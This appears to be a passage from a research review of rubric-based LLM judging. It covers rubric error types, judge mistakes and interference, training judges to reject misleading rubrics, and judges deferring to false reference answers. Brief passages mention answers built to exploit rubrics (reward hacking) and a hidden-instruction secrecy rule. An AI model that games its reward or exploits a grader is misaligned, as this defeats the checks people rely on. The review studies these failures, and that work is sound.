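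Qwen3-32B produced a readable rubric file for only 74.6% of the issues, against 97.8% for Sonnet. Bad formatting explains about one point of the 11-point gap, if an unreadable file amounts to a random choice on an issue of average difficulty. On that assumption, Qwen3-32B's readable rubrics still led to a working fix only about 44% of the time. Its rubrics were also about half as long as Sonnet's. When GPT-5 was asked about each criterion five times, it gave inconsistent verdicts on 9% of Qwen3-32B's criteria and 2% of Sonnet's. When the judge scored fixes written by human developers, they averaged 0.67 out of 1 with Qwen3-32B's rubrics and 0.87 with Opus 4.5's, so Qwen3-32B's criteria penalised correct work more.

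Writing these rubrics takes skill at navigating a codebase, which may widen the gap between models. Writing PaperGym's rubrics doesn't require that skill, and the models that wrote them could see a reference answer, but the choice of model still made a difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Qwen3-8B as the rubric writer, a 1.7B policy's score fell from 14.16 to 12.16 on innovation and from 10.45 to 9.27 on experimental design. The untrained policy scored 10.76 and 8.58, so switching to the smaller writer removed about 60% of the gain from training. The policy learned to match the predictions it made when shown the rubric, with no judge involved, so the drop came directly from the rubrics. However, the test's criteria came from the same pipeline as the original training criteria, which may have favoured DeepSeek's rubrics.

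A small rubric writer can do well if it first learns from a stronger one. In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B policy to answer questions by searching for information in several steps. A second model wrote three criteria for each step and then scored the step. Changing the second model's size hardly affected the policy, which answered 42.8% of questions correctly with a 0.6B model and 42.0% with an 8B one. But every version of the second model had first learned from GPT-5.4's rubrics, and training kept adjusting its scores to match whether the final answer was right. Because the same model wrote the criteria and scored the steps, the result doesn't show how size affects writing alone.

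*Writer-R1* (2026) describes a 4B model that writes rubrics, trained on 19,000 examples from Qwen3-32B. When the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised writing using the 4B model's criteria, the results scored 0.864, compared with 0.838 using human-curated rubrics and 0.849 using rubrics from Kimi K2, another large model. The criteria guided revision and did not determine a training reward, but the result suggests that a small model can learn to write rubrics well.

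A larger judge is not a reliable substitute for a better rubric writer. *EvoLM* (2026) used an 8B model as both writer and policy, with judges ranging from 0.6B to 32B. Training with the 1.7B judge produced the best policy (69.3%), while policies trained with larger judges scored between 66.5% and 69.0%. The paper offers one possible explanation: larger judges can work with vague criteria, so training does less to make the writer's criteria precise.

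### Borrowing from human rubrics

A weak writer can also produce better rubrics when it sees ones that people wrote for similar tasks. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) gave Qwen3-14B 20 related HealthBench questions with their physician-written rubrics. On 300 test questions, the rank correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.426 to 0.545. It reached only 0.466 with 20 random examples and 0.457 when the model was fine-tuned on physicians' rubrics. The related examples also reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed from 56% to 41%, although it repeated itself more. Dhole also tried Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, but they often produced malformed output.

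In one case, Qwen3-14B made a mistake that a simple check could catch. A woman in labour at a rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. Without retrieved examples, the model wrote five criteria with positive points and five with negative points, but all five negative ones describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. The judge adds a criterion's points whenever an answer satisfies it, so an answer that satisfies all ten gains 17 points, loses 17 and scores zero. With retrieved examples, only one criterion had the wrong sign. Such errors may be why the physicians' own answers averaged −0.035 with the rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.366 with human ones.

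Retrieving similar questions can also bring in the wrong requirements. Deng and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a hotel for two nights at no more than $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The rubric for another hotel request might limit the price per night and ignore fees. A restaurant booking's rubric might be more useful because it checks that the total includes every charge. Their system, RubricDuo, therefore indexes human criteria by the requirement they check. It drafts a rubric from similar cases, then refines each criterion using others that check the same thing.

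RubricDuo helped the weakest writer most, raising the judge's accuracy by 9.5 points with Qwen3.5-flash, 6.3 with Qwen3.7-flash and 1.0 with Qwen3.8-flash. Accuracy with all three was then between 53% and 56%, and Qwen3.5-flash with retrieval matched Qwen3.8-flash without it. The index may matter little, since ordinary retrieval with the same draft-and-refine steps came within half a point of RubricDuo. With all three writers, the judge was still about 20 points less accurate than with human rubrics.

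How much the method helps also depends on having expert rubrics from the right field. On HealthBench, RubricDuo raised accuracy from 40.0% to 52.0% using physicians' rubrics, close to the 56.1% achieved by the human rubrics for those questions. With only RubricBench's general-purpose rubrics, it reached 47.9%.

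## What goes wrong between a rubric and a verdict?

A wrong verdict can come from a bad criterion or from a judge that misapplies a good one, and the two need different remedies.

### Seven errors in the rubric

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines four kinds of rubric error and illustrates them with an invented spreadsheet task. A user asks a model to add a Total column to the third-quarter sheet and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric has three criteria: the sheet gains a column labelled Total, each total equals the sum of its row's monthly values, and no other sheet changes.

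One attempt fills the column with formulas. Another calculates the same numbers but pastes them in as constants, which will be wrong once someone corrects a monthly figure. A third uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet. No criterion in the rubric distinguishes formulas from constants, so they get the same score. The rubric also doesn't specify whether a restyled header counts as a change, so the judge has to decide.

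The first four rows of this table follow Hasanbeig and colleagues' definitions. The last three use the same task for errors found in other work.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair criterion | It demands something the task doesn't require, or something the input makes impossible | "The Total header is bold" |
| Missing criterion | Attempts differ in a way that matters, and no criterion covers it | Nothing about formulas or constants |
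| Criterion that separates nothing | Every attempt gets the same verdict | "The sheet has a column labelled Total" |
| Uncheckable criterion | The evidence doesn't settle the verdict | "No other sheet changes", applied to the restyled header |
| Reversed preference | It rewards the worse attempt | "The totals are constants, not formulas" |
| Duplicate | It repeats another criterion, which then counts twice | "The totals are correct" beside "each total equals the sum of its row" |
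| False fact | It requires something untrue, perhaps copied from a wrong reference answer | "The first total is 540", when the row adds up to 450 |

Several of these errors are hard to spot by reading the rubric alone. The three original criteria look complete until someone compares the attempts. A criterion that doesn't distinguish between the attempts may still be worth keeping. If every attempt leaves the other sheets alone, the criterion about them has no effect on the ranking, but a later attempt that deleted a sheet would fail it.

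Duplicate criteria can change how answers rank, even if every verdict is correct. If a rubric has three equally weighted criteria and the writer lists one of them twice, that criterion counts for half the score instead of a third. An answer that satisfies only that criterion rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while an answer that satisfies only the other two falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so the answers tie. A third copy would reverse their original order.

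A rubric can contain false facts whenever its writer relies on a reference answer. Hasanbeig and colleagues had AI reviewers audit 19 spreadsheet tasks whose rubrics had been changed in response to attempts by three strong models. The reviewers judged the benchmark's reference workbook wrong on 11 of them. That rate is surely higher than on ordinary tasks, since strong models had disagreed with the rubric on all 19. Still, a small model that can't do the task is unlikely to notice such a mistake before copying it into the rubric.

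### How much accuracy bad criteria cost

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that a model can judge worse with rubrics it wrote itself than with none. They tested this on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding from JudgeBench, and on about 10,200 pairs for which people had recorded a preference. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote rubrics and judged with them.

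| What the writer saw | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, human preferences | Llama 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 405B, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Task and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Task and sample answers, full method | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the task alone lowered the judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points, and on JudgeBench both judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties may be part of the reason, because the judge picks an answer only if its score is higher, and generic criteria can easily give two answers the same score.

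The instructions probably matter too. They forbid the writer from answering the question in a criterion, so a rubric for a maths problem can check method and presentation but not the result. They also tell the judge to ignore everything outside the criterion, including its own knowledge, so the judge can't make up for what the rubric omits. Instruction-only rubrics don't always do this much harm. In RubricBench, all five judges described earlier did somewhat better with their own rubrics than with none.

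Shen and colleagues' remedy, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts by showing the writer eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The writer drafts a rubric, then splits and filters its criteria in a cycle:

1. If more than two of the sample answers satisfy a criterion, the method treats it as too broad, and the writer proposes two narrower ones.
2. A filter discards any criterion that largely repeats or contradicts another. It also discards any that favours answers from Llama 3 8B over answers from GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's answers are better.
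3. The cycle stops once the filter has rejected 15 proposals.

The average JudgeBench rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. In the draft rubric for a law question, one criterion was whether the answer "correctly considers the legal elements" of malicious prosecution. The refined rubric listed the four elements, which gives the judge something definite to look for.

The method then sets the weights so that criteria with correlated verdicts count for less:

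w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) **1**

Here w is the list of weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's verdicts, and **1** is a vector of ones. Suppose two criteria almost always get the same verdict, a third is unrelated to them, and all three have equal variance. With equal weights, the matching pair would account for 67% of the score. The formula reduces this to about 59%, but the pair would account for 50% if it counted as a single criterion. The weighting removes only about half of the double counting, so the filter has to remove the rest.

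The full method raised GPT-4o's JudgeBench accuracy to 73.3%, recovering the 12.7 points lost to the task-only rubrics and adding 17.7 more. Most of that recovery came from showing the rubric writer sample answers. On human preferences, though, GPT-4o did slightly worse with that step alone than with no rubric, and did better only when the splitting, filtering and weighting were added.

The source of the sample answers also matters. The full method scored 62.3% on JudgeBench when all the samples came from GPT-4o itself, and 72.4% when they all came from Gemini. More than half of the gain over using no rubric therefore depended on having another strong model's answers. A small model that writes rubrics from only its own answers would probably gain less, although these experiments did not test one.

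The refined rubrics also helped in training. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B judged, a 4B policy's score on BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended tasks, rose from 77.9% to 82.8%. With ordinary rubrics written with sample answers in view, it rose to 79.2%.

But the cycle can also introduce errors. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that preferring the stronger model's answers can fail where people want caution, brevity or a refusal. In one of their examples, a user asks for a sales email that is as short as possible. The draft rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The refined rubric had 30, of which only one was about brevity and two rewarded nearly the same claim about search rankings. It also rewarded technical details such as caching, although the draft required the email to leave out implementation details unrelated to benefits. An email that satisfied most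 of the 30 criteria would be long, although the user had asked for a short one.

### When the judge misapplies a sound criterion

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) isolated the judge's errors in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* by using criteria that people had already screened. They collected 2,458 cases, each with one criterion, one AI output and a human label for whether the output satisfied the criterion. The outputs were research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (word fragments) and records of coding sessions averaging 49,400. They scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied criteria the judge passes and the share of unsatisfied criteria it fails, so guessing scores 50%.

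| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges are about as accurate as a human annotator. The 9B judge comes fairly close on reports but falls far behind on coding sessions, where the evidence for one criterion may be scattered across dozens of steps.

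Two kinds of mistake stood out. The first is that judges sometimes accept partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion. In one case, an assistant had a hidden instruction never to reveal secrets and never to mention the rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but cited the rule by name. The judge had to decide whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, and it answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret.

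Judges also add requirements that aren't in the rubric. For example, a judge might fail a summary on "names two risks" because it doesn't explain how the company will manage them. When judging coding sessions, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook a missing step.

These three models rarely made the same mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding, so most errors came from the particular judge rather than from a criterion that all three misjudged. That makes sense because Peng and colleagues had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A rubric written by a small model would not have been screened this way.

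Even a low error rate adds up over a long rubric. If a judge is right on each criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten criteria in a rubric right only 35% of the time. This matters most when an answer has to pass every check.

Better instructions don't reliably help. A prompt that demanded explicit and complete satisfaction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2. A majority vote over three to five verdicts from the same judge helped, but more verdicts added little, because voting can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. *Rulers* (Hong, Yao et al., 2026) lists related problems, including judgments that shift with the prompt, reasoning that cites no checkable evidence, and scores that don't match the scale human graders use.

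### When criteria affect each other

Checking every criterion in one call is cheaper than making a separate call for each. But in Peng and colleagues' coding cases, every judge they tried became less accurate, often by ten points or more, once a call contained four or five criteria.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests this effect, called rubric interference, by keeping the answer and the criterion fixed and changing only the other criteria in the call. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them alone or in a list. Because a rubric has many criteria, every verdict matched for only 36% of the conversations. Repeated runs of the same call agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation does not explain the differences.

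Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones can also change a judge's verdicts. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, all of Qwen3-14B's verdicts stayed the same after reordering in only 26% of cases. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations left all of Qwen3-32B's verdicts unchanged in only 20% of cases.

In one case, Qwen3-14B scored a plausible answer about business ethics that cited no source. When it scored factual support alone, it gave 3 out of 5 because the idea was accurate but had no citation. When it scored the same criterion alongside two others, it gave 2 and no longer credited the answer's accuracy in its explanation. The score it gave for comprehension rose from 3 to 4.

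The proposed fix trains the judge to reason about each criterion in a list as if it saw that criterion alone. This raised the share of ResearchQA cases in which all of Qwen3-8B's verdicts matched from 22% to 59%. But consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate. On HealthBench, training lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 from 77.3% to 73.1% of criteria when it judged them together, close to the 72.9% the untrained model reached when it judged them separately. Neighbouring criteria may sometimes give a small judge useful context.

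Longer lists also seem to make judges more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. The judges included open models with about 30 to 120 billion parameters and the commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each judge checked the rules one at a time, then all together in one call.

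In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant replies that melatonin is generally considered safe for short-term use and says it would probably try it for a few weeks. Liao and colleagues show that Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this reply a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violations when given all 57 rules.

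The researchers call a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the one its separate verdicts on each rule imply. The rate of inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. The overall verdict almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts the judge gave in the same response, so mistakes in combining those verdicts did not cause the inconsistency.

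Some of that rise would occur even if judges never became more lenient. The study counts a conversation as breaking the rule set if any separate check finds a violation. If each check raised a false alarm 2% of the time, 57 independent checks would raise at least one in 68% of harmless conversations. Comparing verdicts on single rules avoids this problem. In that comparison, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, depending on the judge, still showed a significant shift, almost always towards leniency.

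These conversations have no answer key, so leniency is sometimes the better judgment. A judge that sees only the rule "Be creative" might fail a plain medical answer that most people would consider good. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules like this one, but judges also became more lenient about serious rules, such as the one requiring a model to stay within the scope of action agreed with the user.

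### Predicting a verdict without the answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* measures how well a criterion's wording alone predicts the verdict. Qwen2.5-7B judged HealthBench answers from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the question or the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers.

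Criteria that the judge marked as unsatisfied were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not", "fail" and "should". The judge may be reacting to these words, but clinicians may also use them to describe demanding requirements that most answers really do fail.

A second experiment controls for differences in difficulty by holding the criterion fixed. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 such pairs. Flipping a coin for each answer would produce that result 25% of the time. The judge gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4% of pairs, and failed the first and passed the second in 17.8%.

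The researchers also reversed the criterion while keeping the answer fixed. The judge's verdict reversed for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. This result is harder to interpret, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor".

These experiments show that a small judge's verdict can depend surprisingly little on the answer being judged, though some of the test answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. They are much weaker evidence about frontier judges, because Peng and colleagues' best models could not have scored above 85% on screened criteria if their verdicts had depended so little on the answers.

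### How the writer causes errors that look like the judge's

The writer decides how each criterion reads and how many criteria there are, and both affect how often the judge goes wrong.

The criterion "names two risks" doesn't define what counts as a separate risk. If a summary mentions "exposure to changes in currency and interest rates", one judge may count two risks and another may count one. A developer who compares their verdicts might mistake this ambiguity for an unreliable judge.

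Judges can disagree even about rules that people wrote carefully. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, using 5,000 real-world scenarios. For 20 of the rules, judges disagreed in more than half of the scenarios.

Criteria written by a weaker model probably make such disagreements more common. In the software experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-5 judged less consistently with criteria written by Qwen3-32B than with those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the judge's apparent unreliability depended on which model had written the criteria.

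Liao and colleagues' attempts to reduce inconsistency also suggest that the rule writer and the judge both contribute to it. Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules while leaving the judge unchanged also helped. Two revised rule sets made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations newly consistent and only 4.0% newly inconsistent. Both revisions added exceptions and stated which rule takes priority in a conflict. Telling judges to go through every rule in turn was less reliable, reducing inconsistency in three of the six judges and increasing it in two.

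Writing clearer criteria often means writing more of them. "States revenue and names two risks" is easier to check as two criteria, because a judge then can't give full credit to a response that does only one. But a longer rubric costs more to apply, and a developer who puts 20 criteria into one call to save money risks having each verdict influenced by the other 19.

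## Can a judge tell that its rubric is wrong?

A judge given a faulty rubric can follow it, ignore it or report the fault, and the verdict alone doesn't show which it did. When *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reversed a criterion, for example, its 7B judge usually kept the original verdict. That judge would have resisted many bad criteria, but only because it responded so little to any criterion.

Kawabata and Sugawara provide the most direct evidence on detection. They measured how much bad rubrics hurt 8B judges, then trained judges to reject bad rubrics.

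### How much damage a bad rubric does

The two judges, built on Tulu 3 and Qwen3, had to choose the better of two answers, where the worse one had the more attractive style. Untrained copies of the same models wrote five rubrics for each pair after reading both answers. GPT-5 scored every rubric from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2).

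| Rubric | Tulu3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Bad rubrics lowered the Qwen3 judge's accuracy by 11.7 points, so it got at least about 35 of the 300 pairs wrong that it would have got right without a rubric. Random rubrics made little difference on average, although some helped a lot and others did real harm.

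These bad rubrics were worse than ordinary weak ones, because GPT-5 was told to give the lowest score only to rubrics that would lead to the wrong choice. Each rubric also came with a written analysis that sometimes stated which answer was better. Some of the damage may therefore come from judges accepting a wrong verdict in the analysis rather than from applying the rubric's criteria.

GPT-5's scores are also a hopeful sign. The scoring prompt shows both answers but not which one people preferred, yet GPT-5's scores still separated rubrics that helped the small judges from rubrics that hurt them, with a gap in accuracy of 19 points for Tulu3 and 25 for Qwen3. A large model can apparently pick out many of a small model's harmful rubrics when asked to grade them. It is unclear how many GPT-5 missed, and it may simply have decided which answer was better and marked down any rubric that favoured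 the other.

### Training a judge to doubt its rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara's system, C2, needs examples of helpful and misleading rubrics but no human labels for them. It uses the untrained model's confidence in the preferred answer, measured as a margin:

m = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

The model first judges a pair without a rubric, which gives a margin m₀. It then judges the pair with each of 16 rubrics it has written, which gives a margin m for each rubric. A rubric counts as helpful if m > max(0, m₀) and as misleading if m < min(0, m₀). C2 keeps the most extreme rubric of each kind.

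Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 60% without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises this to 80% (margin 1.39) is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% (−0.85) is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 55% (0.20) is neither, because the model still makes the right choice.

These labels describe a rubric's effect on one model and one pair of answers. A sound rubric can be labelled misleading if the model misreads it, and a rubric with no rule against invented risks can still be labelled helpful if neither summary invents any. C2's judge therefore learns to predict whether a rubric will mislead it on a given pair, which is a narrower skill than recognising a bad rubric.

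The writer learns through DPO to prefer the helpful rubrics. The judge learns through GRPO, on some pairs with a rubric and some without. When there is a rubric, the judge must call it helpful or misleading before choosing an answer, and its reward is

R = 0.6 Rₚ + 0.3 Rᵣ + 0.1 R_f

where each term is +1 or −1, for the right choice of answer, the right label for the rubric and the right output format. A judge that picks the right answer but mislabels the rubric gets 0.4 instead of 1.

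In use, the judge is told that the rubric may be wrong and that it should work out what an ideal answer would contain. If it labels the rubric misleading, C2 discards the verdict and has the judge compare the answers again without a rubric.

In one published case, the task was to write a function that splits text at commas and spaces, but the rubric wrongly required words containing commas to stay intact. The judge rejected the rubric and chose the right answer. In another case, a user in Scotland asked whether heating one room with electricity would be cheaper than heating the whole house with gas. The judge rejected a useful rubric because the rubric didn't mention the user's covered radiators, then chose a short answer with no evidence for its claim.

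A judge can also recognise a good rubric and still reach the wrong verdict. In a third case, the rubric included a correct warning about an infinite loop. The judge accepted the rubric but mixed up the two answers and picked the one with the loop.

### When rejecting rubrics pays

Kawabata and Sugawara then varied the share of bad rubrics in the 300 pairs. The ordinary judges had no way to reject a rubric.

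| Bad rubrics | Ordinary Qwen3 | C2 Qwen3 | Ordinary Tulu3 | C2 Tulu3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 76% | 53% | 51% |
| 90% | 52% | 70% | 39% | 46% |

The trained Qwen3 judge lost 6 points as the share of bad rubrics grew, while the ordinary one lost 21. The Tulu3 result is much weaker. When 90% of the rubrics were bad, the trained Tulu3 judge scored 46%, below the 50.3% that the ordinary judge reached without a rubric. When only 10% were bad, it did slightly worse than the ordinary judge, probably because it rejected useful rubrics.

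A simple calculation shows why rejecting rubrics can backfire. Let b be the share of bad rubrics, t the share of bad rubrics the judge rejects, and f the share of good rubrics it rejects by mistake. Let g, d and n be its accuracy with good rubrics, bad rubrics and no rubric. If rejections are unrelated to how hard a pair is, falling back to rubric-free judgment changes accuracy by

b·t·(n − d) − (1 − b)·f·(g − n)

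For the ordinary Qwen3 judge, n − d is 11.7 points and g − n is 13.7. If half the rubrics are bad, the fallback helps as long as t is more than about 1.2 times f. If only 10% are bad, t must be more than 10.5 times f, so a judge that catches 80% of the bad rubrics must reject fewer than 8% of the good ones. C2's training used equal numbers of helpful and misleading rubrics, which may make its judge reject too many rubrics from a writer whose rubrics are usually good.

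### Does C2 match a larger writer?

According to the abstract of C2's paper, the method lets an 8B judge match the performance it would reach with rubrics from a model four times larger. Averaged over four preference tests, the claim holds for one of the two judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Rubrics from Qwen3-32B | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7% | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| Tulu3-8B | 55.0% | 70.4% | 58.3% |

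C2 improved Tulu3 by only 3.3 points, compared with 15.4 for the larger model's rubrics. With Qwen3, C2 matched those rubrics only on average, scoring 3.2 points higher on RM-Bench and 2.9 lower on RewardBench2.

Extra computation doesn't fully explain C2's gains. C2 uses about 2.4 times as many tokens as a single ordinary judgment, but on RewardBench it stayed two to three points ahead of an ordinary judge that used the same number of tokens for majority voting. C2 also improved training. A Tulu3 policy trained with DPO on pairs chosen by C2 had a length-adjusted win rate of 25.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.0% when the ordinary judge chose the pairs. For Qwen3, the win rates were 40.9% and 38.2%.

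Kawabata and Sugawara removed parts of C2 one at a time to see which mattered, and averaged the scores on three of the tests. Replacing the critical judge with an ordinary one lowered the average by 1.8 points for Tulu3 and 2.3 for Qwen3, while leaving the writer untrained lowered it by 1.2 and 1.5. They conclude that critical judging matters more than better writing, but the two effects differ by less than a point, and scores on single tests varied by about that much between training runs. Removing the misleading rubrics from training had a clearer effect, lowering the average by 3.6 and 2.8 points, so a judge seems to need practice with bad rubrics to learn when to reject one.

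The large gain that Tulu3 got from the 32B writer probably came partly from the writer's own verdicts. Using the same prompt, Qwen3-8B wrote a rubric for a number problem that treats 72 as correct and gives 120 as an example of an incorrect value, and those are the final values in the two answers. Tulu3's scores with the 32B writer's rubrics fit this explanation, because they rose most on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. They rose from 35.8% to 59.2% there, compared with gains of 11 to 14 points on the other three tests. Scoring Qwen3-32B as a judge on the same pairs would show how much of the gain its verdicts could explain.

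C2's writer and judge were the same size, so its results can't show whether a much stronger judge would reject a rubric that contained a small writer's wrong solution.

### Strong judges with a wrong answer key

Experiments with false reference answers come closer, because a false reference works much like a rubric with a false fact. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to corrupt the solutions to 1,151 school and university physics questions, for instance by flipping a sign or doubling the main number. Five large models then marked answers that GPT-3.5 had written. The table gives their average error against human marks, as a share of the available marks.

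| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

Every judge marked far more accurately with no solution than with a false one, so their marking errors didn't come from a lack of physics knowledge. DeepSeek, which wrote the false solutions, was the least accurate marker without a solution. The stronger judges were therefore following a weaker model's text, although the researchers had told DeepSeek to include the mistakes. The judges were told to compare each answer strictly with the solution and could return only a mark. They may have noticed the mistakes in the solution but had no way to report them.

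The false solutions did less harm to the ranking of answers. GPT-5.2's rank correlation with the human marks fell from 0.80 to 0.64. But each question had only one answer, so this ranking compares answers to different questions. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, and if the solution to that question is wrong, the correct answers in the group could all score below one that repeats the mistake.

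*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with business, finance, maths and reasoning questions. It measured judges' agreement with human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, five judges with at least 7B parameters averaged 0.69 with correct human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. They averaged 0.50 with references taken from unrelated questions, so plausible wrong references misled them but irrelevant ones did not.

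Judges sometimes overrule a wrong reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw a few clear cases, but when a judge accepted a correct answer despite a wrong reference, it was mostly because of bad reasoning, such as a false claim that the answer agreed with the reference.

Overruling was much more common in *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones. The researchers wanted judges to follow the reference even when it was wrong, so they counted overruling as a failure. On science questions with a random false answer, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the reference only 49.8% of the time, down from 98.5% with the true answer. GPT-5's matched 95.3% of the time, down from 97.6%. The researchers kept only false answers that conflicted with the judges' own, so GPT-5 was grading by an answer it would not have given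 itself.

Judges overruled the reference less often when its false answer was plausible, and GPT-4o's agreement with the reference rose to 77.1%. A small writer's mistakes are likely to be plausible, so even a judge willing to overrule the reference may miss them. Model size didn't predict which judges would follow the reference. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to use the reference made it overrule less, though it still did so often.

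Strong judges may also defer to a summary even when they have the original evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests judges that receive a set of documents and a record of which document replaced which. When the record conflicted with the documents, these judges followed the record, though the paper doesn't claim that judges do this in general.

These results suggest that a capable judge with ordinary instructions will often enforce a factual error in its rubric that it could have caught. They are weaker evidence about how judges handle missing criteria, which RubricBench found to be the main fault in model-written rubrics. A judge can catch a factual error if it knows the right answer, but to notice a missing criterion it has to work out for itself what the task requires and compare that with the rubric.

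### What the judge falls back on

A judge that rejects its rubric must rely on its own ability. Krumdick and colleagues found that when GPT-4o compared two answers without a reference, its agreement with experts was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't. A correct human reference raised agreement on the latter to 0.83. Relying on the judge's own ability therefore looks most promising when the judge is much better at the task than the rubric's writer, which is often the reason for using a larger judge.

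Letting the judge reject criteria works badly when the writer has information that the judge lacks, such as the hidden user preferences that Asawa and colleagues' advisor learned. A criterion based on such a preference could look arbitrary to a larger judge, and rejecting it would remove what the small writer contributed.

Rubric-free judgment can also help detect faulty rubrics without replacing them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in training rewards, describes a case in which a strong judge applied the rubrics during training, yet rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Rubric-free judges also have biases, but a disagreement that large is a good reason to inspect the rubrics.

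### Testing a small writer with a large judge

No published experiment appears to test whether a much larger judge detects the faults in a small model's rubrics. The software experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues had a small enough writer and a large enough judge, but the researchers didn't ask the judge whether the rubrics were sound. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) held fixed a GPT-written rubric and an answer designed to exploit it, and switched the judge between Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In all 60 cases, the finding on whether the answer had exploited the rubric stayed the same, but only ten of those cases could have shown a change.

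A proper test could start from the design of Zhang and colleagues, who kept the judge fixed and changed only the rubric. A 4B model would write rubrics from the task alone, so the rubrics couldn't convey a verdict on particular answers. Experts would mark the faults in each rubric before any model judged with it. The test would also need sound rubrics written by experts, to measure false alarms, and copies with one planted fault each, such as a deleted criterion or a false claim. Judges ranging from 4B to the largest available would first compare the answers without a rubric, to establish what each could do alone, and then with the same set of rubrics.

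Each judge would work under three sets of instructions. One would tell it to apply the rubric, as most pipelines do. Another would tell it to apply the rubric but report any fault it found. The last would show it only the task and the rubric and ask whether the rubric was right. On pairs where following the faulty rubric leads to the wrong answer, the second set of instructions separates four outcomes:

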